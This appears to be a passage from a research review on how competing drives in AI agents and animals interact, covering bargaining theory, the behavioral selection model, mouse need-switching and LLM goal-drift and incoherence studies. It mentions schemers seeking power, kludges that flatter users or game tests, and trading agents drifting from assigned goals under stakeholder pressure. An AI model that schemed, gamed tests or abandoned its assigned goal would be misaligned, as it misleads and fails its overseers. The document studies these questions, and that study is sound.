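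### Giving weight to the better forecaster

A drive could also gain control under the terms of a fair bargain. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two parties, such as two nations, that build one machine to act for both but have different goals and different beliefs about what the machine will observe. Critch asks what the machine must do for its policy to be Pareto optimal, meaning that, judged by each party's own beliefs, no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other.

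The machine starts with a weight for each party, $w_1$ and $w_2$. After making observations $o$, it must choose the action that maximises

$$w_1\,P_1(o)\,E_1[U_1] + w_2\,P_2(o)\,E_2[U_2]$$

Here $P_i(o)$ is the probability party $i$ would have assigned to those observations, given the machine's past actions, and $E_i[U_i]$ is the utility party $i$ would expect if the machine took the action. The machine therefore shifts priority toward whichever party predicted its observations better.

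Suppose the robot's delivery drive and charging drive struck such a bargain with equal weights. The delivery drive's forecast gives an 80% chance that a certain bridge is open, while the charging drive's forecast gives 40%. The robot finds the bridge open. The weights become 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, or 2/3 and 1/3 when scaled to add up to 1. If the forecasts stay the same and the bridge is open again the next day, the weights become 4/5 and 1/5. After ten open days, the delivery drive has 1,024 times the charging drive's weight. If the bridge had been closed on the first day, the charging drive would have had 3/4 of the weight.

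The parties have good reason to agree to this. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 20 from half the cake, 30 from all of it and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green, though neither cares about the colour. If the robot splits the cake evenly, each gets 20. The robot could instead give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. This is in effect a bet on the colour, and because both expect to win, each has an expected utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27.

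Critch and Russell prove that no fixed weights can achieve this. Let Alice's weight be $w$. Giving her the whole cake scores $30w$ and splitting it scores 20, so she gets it all only if $w$ is above 2/3, and then she gets it all whatever the colour. If the weights can shift, Alice and Bob can start out equal. If the cake then turns out to be red, Alice's weight rises to 0.9 and the robot gives her all of it.

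A drive could therefore gain power over everything the agent does by correctly predicting something irrelevant to its aims, such as the colour of a cake. Critch suggests that a person whose values shifted this way might feel they had answered a moral question by observing the world.

A drive can't gain weight this way if the drives share one world model, because they then make the same predictions, $P_1(o)$ and $P_2(o)$ cancel out, and the weights don't change. Heuristics that haven't yet pooled their knowledge, like Ruthenis's separate cat and mouse detectors, can make different predictions, but they are too simple to bargain. An agent would need drives that are sophisticated enough to bet but make separate forecasts, which is an odd combination for drives that share a planner.

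The theorem also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. The loser has to honour the bet too, as Critch and Russell note when they discuss contracts. A charging drive whose weight has shrunk to almost nothing would benefit from breaking the bargain if it could. Pareto optimality doesn't protect the weaker party either. Critch points out that a machine that serves one party and ignores the other is Pareto optimal, because any change that helped the second party would make the first worse off.

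### Patterns that get themselves selected

Training might favour a dominant drive more directly. In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model to analyse which cognitive patterns influence an AI system's behaviour after deployment. In this model, patterns keep their influence if the behaviour they produce during training causes training to preserve them.

A later post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three kinds of pattern that would do well under selection. A fitness-seeker has selection, or something close to it such as reward, as its final goal. A schemer seeks selection only as a means to long-term power, which it could use for almost any goal. A kludge pursues several narrower aims that happened to lead to selection in training, such as flattering the user or writing code that passes specific tests without solving the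 problem.

If there is a single best way to behave in training, all three behave that way, so selection on behaviour doesn't favour any of them. For example, a kludge could be a coalition of drives, and training would reward it as much as a fitness-seeker, which has one goal. This weakens the argument that selection on behaviour leads one drive to take over the planner.

A capable system that seeks reward and a kludge of drives tuned to its training tasks could both cheat on tests, so cheating alone doesn't show whether one drive dominates. The two would behave differently later, as new ways to get reward became available. The reward-seeking system would look for them, while the kludge would be unlikely to pursue radically new strategies competently.

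Training can keep many patterns in a single network, each of which leads to reward in its own contexts. The robot's delivery drive leads to reward when the tray is full, and its charging drive does so when the battery is low. It can also be misleading, then, to ask which pattern is best at getting selected, because the question suggests that only one can persist.

Turner also objects more generally to arguments from selection. He imagines a gunsmith who knows no biology and reasons that wolves with sniper rifles would be much fitter than other wolves, so wolves will evolve sniper rifles. The rifles would be an advantage, but no series of mutations leads to them. Likewise, a drive that controlled the whole agent might earn slightly more reward than a coalition, but training could produce such a drive only if a series of small changes led to it.

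The post on the behavioral selection model says the model leaves out reflection, which might be the main cause of AI systems' motivations. It also predicts that those motivations will keep changing while systems are in use, especially if the systems gain better memory, can learn continually and can deliberately control their own learning. A drive would have the best chance of weakening its rivals or interfering with reflection under those conditions.

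In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that language models learn to simulate many characters from the text they first train on, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, the Assistant does come to dominate, but it is a whole character that could have several drives of its own. It dominates because later training selected it, so it needn't have outmanoeuvred the other characters.

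### What holds a drive back

An agent's other drives can oppose a takeover if they can foresee it. Ruthenis describes two ways this can happen. Usually a drive bids against a change because of what the change would lead to. For example, people don't want to be made to hate their loved ones, because they would then make their loved ones unhappy. Turner relies on the same kind of resistance when he expects the diamond drive to block a utility function that leads to fewer diamonds. Some drives may also represent themselves in the world model and bid directly for their own survival, as when someone likes a trait simply because it is part of who they are.

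Other drives have no such protection. Ruthenis's examples are a crippling fear of spiders and a drug addiction, which people may plan to get rid of through therapy. A fear of spiders makes someone avoid spiders, but it doesn't make them avoid therapy, at least until the therapy involves exposure to spiders.

Starvation is hard for a drive to resist for the same reason. Suppose someone decides at breakfast to walk to work along the river instead of past the sweet shop. The craving for sweets isn't active at breakfast, so it doesn't bid against the plan. To do so, it would have to be active already and connect the river path with fewer sweets over the coming months, which an ordinary craving can't do. Rival drives are therefore most likely to resist successfully when a plan explicitly includes removing them, and least likely when the change is gradual.

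A drive is also harder to keep in control when its strength depends on the situation. In W-learning, for instance, each drive has a separate weight for each situation, so the drive that leads in one may not lead in the next. Ruthenis describes a person who values their life above everything and lives in a surveillance state that demands a certain ideology. They may suppress all their natural responses and display only approved values, but a strong enough trigger, such as the love of their child, can still break through. A drive that has dominated for years may therefore lose control in a kind of situation that did not arise during those years.

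Training helps preserve useful rival drives. If the robot's delivery drive always overrode its charging drive, the battery would run flat, the robot would lose reward, and training would weaken whatever had overridden the charging drive. This protection lasts only while the rival contributes something that the dominant drive can't. A delivery drive that could plan for recharging would make the charging drive redundant.

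None of this reinforcement happens in a network whose weights are frozen. Starvation is impossible because drives can't fade from disuse, but a drive that training had already weakened would stay weak. Any new takeover would have to come from the network's reasoning while it runs.

### What experiments have tested

Chan doesn't cite an experiment in which a drive that plans ahead starves another. Part of the argument, that an agent can get stuck because it doesn't learn about what it avoids, has better support. Chan's textbook example is a Q-learning agent in a predictable environment that starts with pessimistic estimates and always takes the action that looks best. Once it receives any reward along one path, it follows that path forever, even if others are much better. This happens without any drive planning it. Chan expects current techniques, such as starting from broad pretraining or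 adding rewards for exploring, to prevent many such failures.

Work on agents with several built-in drives suggests the opposite. In Dulberg and colleagues' four-resource agent, the drives seem to have helped each other learn. But no drive alone controlled where the agent went, and the agent had no planner that could have steered it away from a rival drive's resource.

The maze network is pulled toward both the cheese and the corner, which is some evidence that two influences can survive training together. But the two rarely conflicted during training, so training had little opportunity to strengthen one and weaken the other.

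The closest result on interference with reflection is Gurnee and colleagues' experiment in training a language model to reflect on ethical principles. The model's behaviour improved, which supports the premise that changing what a model says on reflection can change what it does elsewhere. However, the researchers made this change themselves, so the result doesn't show that a drive inside a model can do the same to its rivals.

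The wildfire is still a thought experiment. Critch's result is a theorem about optimal policies, and neither of the two papers tests it on a trained agent. The post on the behavioral selection model is also conceptual. Marks and colleagues say they survey several kinds of empirical evidence for their model, including from models' behaviour and internals, but their model concerns how a character is selected, not how drives compete.

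Whether avoidance starves a drive would be fairly easy to test in a small agent. Researchers could train an agent to collect two resources in separate rooms until it reliably sought both, then make copies of it and continue training. Some copies would choose which rooms to enter, while the researchers would regularly place the others in both rooms. The researchers would then put every copy in the room that the first group had come to avoid. If avoidance does starve a drive, the first group should seek the resource there less than the other copies do. Running the experiment with and without weight decay would show whether the drive had faded or had only been inactive outside its context.

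## Whether competing drives make an agent steady or erratic

When drives take turns controlling the planner, the switching threshold can determine whether an agent is steady or erratic. A delivery robot that keeps turning back at the same lamp-post may have the same two drives as one that finishes each errand before starting the next, and differ only in that threshold.

### Two steps from food to water

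Suppose an animal's food and water are two steps apart (all the numbers here are invented). Each step it spends at the food lowers its hunger by 1, and each step at the water lowers its thirst by 1. It can't eat or drink while walking. It switches when the other need is larger by $k$, the switching threshold.

When the animal sets off for the food, its hunger is $k$ above its thirst. It leaves again when its thirst is $k$ above its hunger, so a full bout of eating lasts $2k$ steps. Each bout costs 2 steps of walking, so the share of time the animal spends eating or drinking is

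$$\frac{2k}{2k+2} = \frac{k}{k+1}$$

This is one half at $k=1$ and four fifths at $k=4$. By this measure, a more stubborn animal always does better.

But the formula assumes needs don't grow. Suppose hunger and thirst each grow by 0.3 with every step, wherever the animal is. Both start at 5, a need of 12 is fatal, and the animal begins at the food.

| Threshold | Useful time by the formula | What happens |
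|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Starves after about 130 steps, and is nearly dead of thirst too |
| 4 | 80% | Survives, with neither need ever above 7 |
| 12 | 92% | Dies of thirst after 24 steps without leaving the food |

The two needs together grow by 0.6 per step. With a threshold of 1, the animal removes only 0.5 per step on average, so its total need slowly rises. With a threshold of 12, it dies before its thirst reaches 12, the lowest level at which it could leave the food.

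The drives are the same in every row, but the threshold determines whether competition between them makes the animal dither, cope, or stay so steady that it never drinks. The best threshold also depends on the surroundings. If the food and water were ten steps apart, only a threshold of about 8 would keep the animal alive. At 6 it would spend too much time walking, and at 9 it would die on the way to the water.

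### Persistence in animals

In the early 1970s, the ethologist David McFarland was studying how animals divide their time between feeding and drinking. Later experiments, including one he published with a colleague in 1978, found that animals make longer visits and switch less often when their food sources are further apart, so they seem to adjust their persistence to how long switching takes. *Cross inhibition improves activity selection when switching incurs time costs* (Marshall, Favreau-Peigné and colleagues, 2015) cites such results for several species, including locusts and grasshoppers.

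An animal doesn't need to calculate a threshold to do this. In 1985, Alasdair Houston and B. Sumida proposed a model in which eating temporarily strengthens the tendency to eat. The tendency equals the animal's deficit $x$ plus a boost $f$, which changes at the rate

$$\dot f = -\beta\,\dot x - \alpha f$$

While the animal eats, its deficit falls, so $-\beta\,\dot x$ is positive and makes the boost grow, while the second term makes it fade. If eating reduces the deficit at a constant rate $g$, the boost levels off at $\beta g/\alpha$. In one of Marshall and colleagues' simulations, $\beta$ is 2, $g$ is 0.2 and $\alpha$ is 1, so the boost levels off at 0.4. Thirst then has to exceed hunger by about 0.4 before the animal leaves its food, so the boost acts much like a switching threshold.

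Marshall and colleagues added inhibition between the drives, so that a strong drive to eat directly weakened the drive to drink, and the reverse. Their simulated animal couldn't eat or drink while moving between food and water, and it could be interrupted at any moment. They scored it by the sum of its squared deficits at the interruption, so deficits of 4 and 0 counted as twice as bad as deficits of 2 and 2.

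The best settings included this inhibition at all the travel times and interruption rates in the simulations. It pushed the drives' strengths apart, and the animal switched less often, in irregular bouts. The benefit was modest, since the best and worst settings differed by a little over 12% on average. The simulated animals' deficits didn't grow over time, so the simulations leave out the danger that killed the most stubborn animal in the table.

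If an animal loses nothing by switching between activities, its best policy is to always serve its largest need, even if that means alternating constantly and appearing to dither.

### Mice that were hungry and thirsty

Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, put mice in the position of Buridan's ass. They restricted the mice's food and water, held their heads still, and placed two spouts within equal reach, one for salted liquid food and the other for water. When a particular odour signalled that a reward was available, the mouse's first lick determined which one it got.

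Over hundreds of trials, the mice chose one reward many times in a row, then suddenly switched, and they continued until they were full. The data from 22 sessions with 15 mice did not fit random choice or either of two rules the mice might have followed. If they had put one need first, they would have satisfied it completely before turning to the other. If they had always served the larger need, they would have started to alternate regularly once the two were about equal.

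When hunger and thirst were about equal, a mouse repeated its last choice more than 90% of the time, and that choice predicted its next one better than its needs did. The lengths of these bouts of repeated choices fitted a process with a constant 6.1% chance of ending after each choice, which implies an average of about 16 choices. About half of the bouts would end within 11 choices, but 15% would last for more than 30.

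This persistence is surprising, because switching spouts took the mouse almost no effort. Perhaps mice evolved to persist because food and water are usually further apart in the wild. Mice that were free to move around a chamber also chose in bouts, though they had to run across it for every reward, even when they repeated a choice.

The study defined a mouse's thirst as the amount of water it would go on to collect before stopping, so a mouse that stopped drinking for some other reason would count as less thirsty. A separate experiment avoided this problem by using light to activate thirst neurons in hungry mice for ten seconds at a time. Sometimes a mouse switched from food to water, and sometimes it carried on eating. When a mouse switched, it often kept choosing water for at least ten seconds after the light went off.

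The researchers also recorded from many brain regions at once in seven mice. About a fifth of the neurons carried information about the next choice during the second before the odour arrived, when the mouse couldn't tell whether a reward was coming. The researchers could predict the choice with high accuracy from all the recorded neurons together. The prediction got worse just before a switch, as if the brain's state were near the border between two goals. No single region appeared to control the switches, although the probes sampled only a small part of the brain.

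Richman and colleagues modelled this state as a ball rolling over a landscape with one well for food, another for water and a third for other needs. Greater thirst makes the water well deeper. In simplified notation, the ball's position $z$ changes according to

$$dz = -a\,\nabla U(z)\,dt + b\,dW$$

where $U$ is the height of the landscape, $a$ sets how strongly its slope pulls the ball, and $b$ sets the strength of the random noise $dW$. The ball usually stays in one well, but a run of random pushes can carry it into another. With too much noise, the mouse would keep switching. With too little, it would get stuck.

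The researchers fitted the model's three adjustable parameters to the choice data, so its other predictions test it better than its match to the lengths of the bouts. In the model, a longer wait between choices gives the ball more time to wander, which makes a switch more likely even if neither need has changed. The mice showed the same trend. The model also predicted that artificial thirst would shift the brain's state toward water on only some occasions, and recordings from two mice matched this prediction.

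Liqun Luo, who led the study, told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news outlet, that the switching lets mice meet both needs over time without getting stuck in indecision. The mice are therefore unpredictable from one bout to the next but reliable over a session. They could choose between only two licks, so the study doesn't show how drives would share a planner.

### Three kinds of unsteadiness

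An agent can be unsteady in at least three ways. It may switch behavior with context, as the delivery robot does when its battery runs low. It may vary at random, doing different things in the same context. Or it may drift, so that its response to a given context changes permanently.

Researchers can tell these apart in a computer program by saving its complete state and running it again.

| Kind | Several runs from one saved state | The same context much later |
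|---|---|---|
| Switching with context | Same action | Same action |
| Random variation | Different actions | Different actions, with the same odds |
| Lasting drift | Same action or same odds | A new action or new odds |

An agent with competing drives should change its behavior as its context changes, since each drive is active only in some situations. A money pump would exploit this kind of unsteadiness.

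Competition between drives should make an agent's behavior vary randomly only if there is some randomness in the agent or in how control passes between drives. If a fixed rule adds up the bids and the bids are always the same, the agent will always choose the same plan. With noise, behavior should vary most when the drives are closely matched. For example, if each drive's bid varies randomly by up to 1 in either direction, a drive that bids 5 on average will sometimes outbid one that averages 6, but a drive that averages 2 will never outbid one that averages 9.

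Lasting drift in an agent's behavior requires a change in its drives or in the rule that decides between them. Continued reinforcement could cause such a change, for example when one drive deprives another of reinforcement. Competition alone can't cause lasting drift in a network with frozen weights.

A switching threshold can make an agent look random when it isn't. Suppose the animal between food and water has a threshold of 4, with hunger at 6 and thirst at 5. It eats if it is at the food and drinks if it is at the water. An observer who recorded only its needs would see it do different things in seemingly identical conditions, because the record would leave out what the animal was already doing. The mice's current activity was also the best predictor of their choices.

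### Trading agents that lose their goal

Language models can also get stuck on what they were doing before. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, gave four models a simulated investment fund to manage and a goal, such as minimising the emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The models then faced pressure toward a competing goal, such as emails from stakeholders who wanted more profit. None of the messages directly told a model to change its goal.

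The researchers measured drift by comparing how much of its budget a model put into suitable stocks with and without the pressure. A model that invested 80% in them without pressure and 60% under pressure had a drift score of 0.2. They ran each test with 20 random seeds.

All four models drifted when given a simple statement of the goal. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was to make profits. Telling a model to pursue only its assigned goal greatly reduced the drift.

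In a harder test, the model had to pursue profit for a while as a step toward cutting emissions, then return to its original goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of trading for profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks in all 240 runs, and even after 64 rounds it failed only slightly at selling the wrong ones. Models were generally worse at selling unsuitable stocks they already held than at avoiding new ones.

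To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token (a unit of text). Drift was much lower in most cases, so distance from the original instructions wasn't the main cause. They then kept the structure of the conversation but replaced the model's side with random strings. Drift rose with the amount of random text, which suggests that models copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour. Most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant, and the researchers call the result only suggestive.

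This habit of copying resembles the persistence of the mice. Repeating the last choice helps a mouse avoid dithering, but it keeps a trading agent from returning to its goal. The habit is also closer to a heuristic than a drive, because it doesn't push the agent toward any particular outcome.

Another finding fits competition between drives better. While designing the test, the researchers noticed that messages worked best when they appealed to being helpful, harmless or honest, qualities developers train models to have. An email explaining how higher profits would help pension funds worked better than a blunt demand. A trained drive to be helpful may have been competing with the goal in the instructions. But a model with the single overall aim of being helpful might also change its investments after reading such an email, because the email changed its view of what would help.

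The goal drift in this experiment isn't lasting drift in the sense used here. Text accumulated in the models' context, but their weights didn't change, so a new conversation would start with the original tendencies. The experiment also tested only goals given in instructions, in one artificial setting, and all four models are now old. Arike and colleagues advise against using the test to compare future models because Claude 3.5 Sonnet already did so well on it. A later paper, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), argues, as its subtitle puts it, that contextual pressure can undermine agents' goals.

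### Consistent preferences and inconsistent errors

Two other lines of research seem to disagree about whether more capable models are steadier. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tests whether models' stated preferences across many scenarios fit a utility function, which gives each outcome a score. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can fit its choices. The paper reports that preferences become more coherent as models become more capable, and argues that models are forming value systems of their own.

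These results call for caution because they are stated preferences, and a model might pursue something else when it acts. A weak model may also contradict itself because it misunderstands the questions, so a stronger model's consistency could reflect better reading rather than more unified goals. And consistent choices don't show that only one drive produced them. Wentworth and Lorell's pizza committee, for instance, ranks all its toppings once its members have made a deal.

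By contrast, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found that models' errors become less consistent the longer they reason. They ran each model at least 30 times on the same task and divided its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from each other. "Error-incoherence" is variance's share of the total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

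A model can improve while its error-incoherence, the share of its squared error that comes from variance, rises. Suppose a robot should stop at a door but overshoots by 4 metres on half its trips and 2 metres on the rest. Its average overshoot is 3 metres, so the squared bias is 9, the variance is 1, and error-incoherence is 10%. After more training, it overshoots by 2 metres on half its trips and stops correctly on the rest. The squared bias is now 1 and the variance is still 1, so error-incoherence is 50%, even though the robot is no more erratic than before and has lost most of its consistent error.

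Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. In every setting, error-incoherence was higher on tasks where models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder tasks usually take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same task. The longer attempts were still more incoherent, with about the same accuracy.

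Longer reasoning may be partly a symptom of incoherence, though. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for all but Sonnet 4. A model that is struggling with a task may write more as it tries different approaches, whereas a larger budget may give it more chances to correct itself.

Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent on easy general-knowledge questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose, and the trend was noisy. Averaging answers from several attempts reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts. Averaging is harder with actions in the world, because an agent usually can't undo one attempt before making the next.

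Some of the measured variance may also come from the model switching its behavior as the context changes. On the science and general-knowledge questions, the prompt for each run included a different random selection of worked examples.

*Utility Engineering* measures whether a model's preferences are consistent across many choices, while Hägele and colleagues measure whether a model's mistakes on one task resemble each other. A model could have consistent preferences and still make varied mistakes, just as a chess player who wants to win every game can lose each one through a different blunder.

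Even noisy preferences can fit a utility function. Suppose a model chooses A over B in 70% of runs and B over C in 70%. In a standard model of noisy choice, the two odds of 7 to 3 multiply to 49 to 9, so A should beat C in about 84% of runs. If it does, one set of utilities fits all three results, even though the model gives the less likely answer in 30% of runs for two of the pairs.

The two papers raise different concerns about advanced systems. *Utility Engineering* warns about the values that models are developing. Hägele and colleagues expect failures on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But most of their tasks had correct answers that training had also aimed at, and they say that poorly specified training objectives could make bias dominate instead. Their results are therefore weak evidence about a model that has learned to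 want something its developers didn't intend. A more direct test would measure a model's preferences first, then give it long tasks and check whether its failures tended to bring about the outcomes it preferred.

### Unsteady agents with nothing to fight over

An agent can be erratic without competing drives. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks on a single objective, imitating a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so inconsistency made up a growing share of their remaining error. They seemed to learn where to go sooner than they learned to follow a long path there reliably.

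Language models also usually pick each word partly at random, and an early difference can change everything that follows. The researchers suggest that such variation builds up over many steps unless something corrects it, though they didn't test the cause. The same buildup could happen as easily in a wrapper-mind as in a coalition of drives.

Steady behaviour doesn't show that an agent has only one drive, because a high switching threshold or a lasting bargain between two drives can make them look like one. Behaviour can also fail to show how control passes from one drive to another. Houston and Sumida compared their model, in which eating strengthens the tendency to eat, with an earlier one in which the current activity suppresses competing activities. Both models fitted the observed behaviour of animals, so that behaviour alone couldn't show which was right.

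The pattern of an agent's failures would still be a clue to their cause. If the delivery robot's two drives are competing, its failed trips should mostly end at the dock or the customer's door, and it should waver most when the drives are about equally strong. If it has one drive and poor control, it might end up in streets where it can neither dock nor deliver. The variance in where trips end can't distinguish these cases on its own, because trips that end in two places can be as spread out as trips that end in twenty.

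Researchers could also suppress one influence at a time in a robot that wavers. If competition causes the wavering, suppressing either influence should make the robot steadier, but if the cause is noise in its steering, the robot should stay just as erratic. Greater steadiness alone wouldn't rule out a single valuation that gives the dock and the door nearly equal scores, because lowering one score would also stop the wavering. The researchers would still have to show that each influence keeps working without the other.
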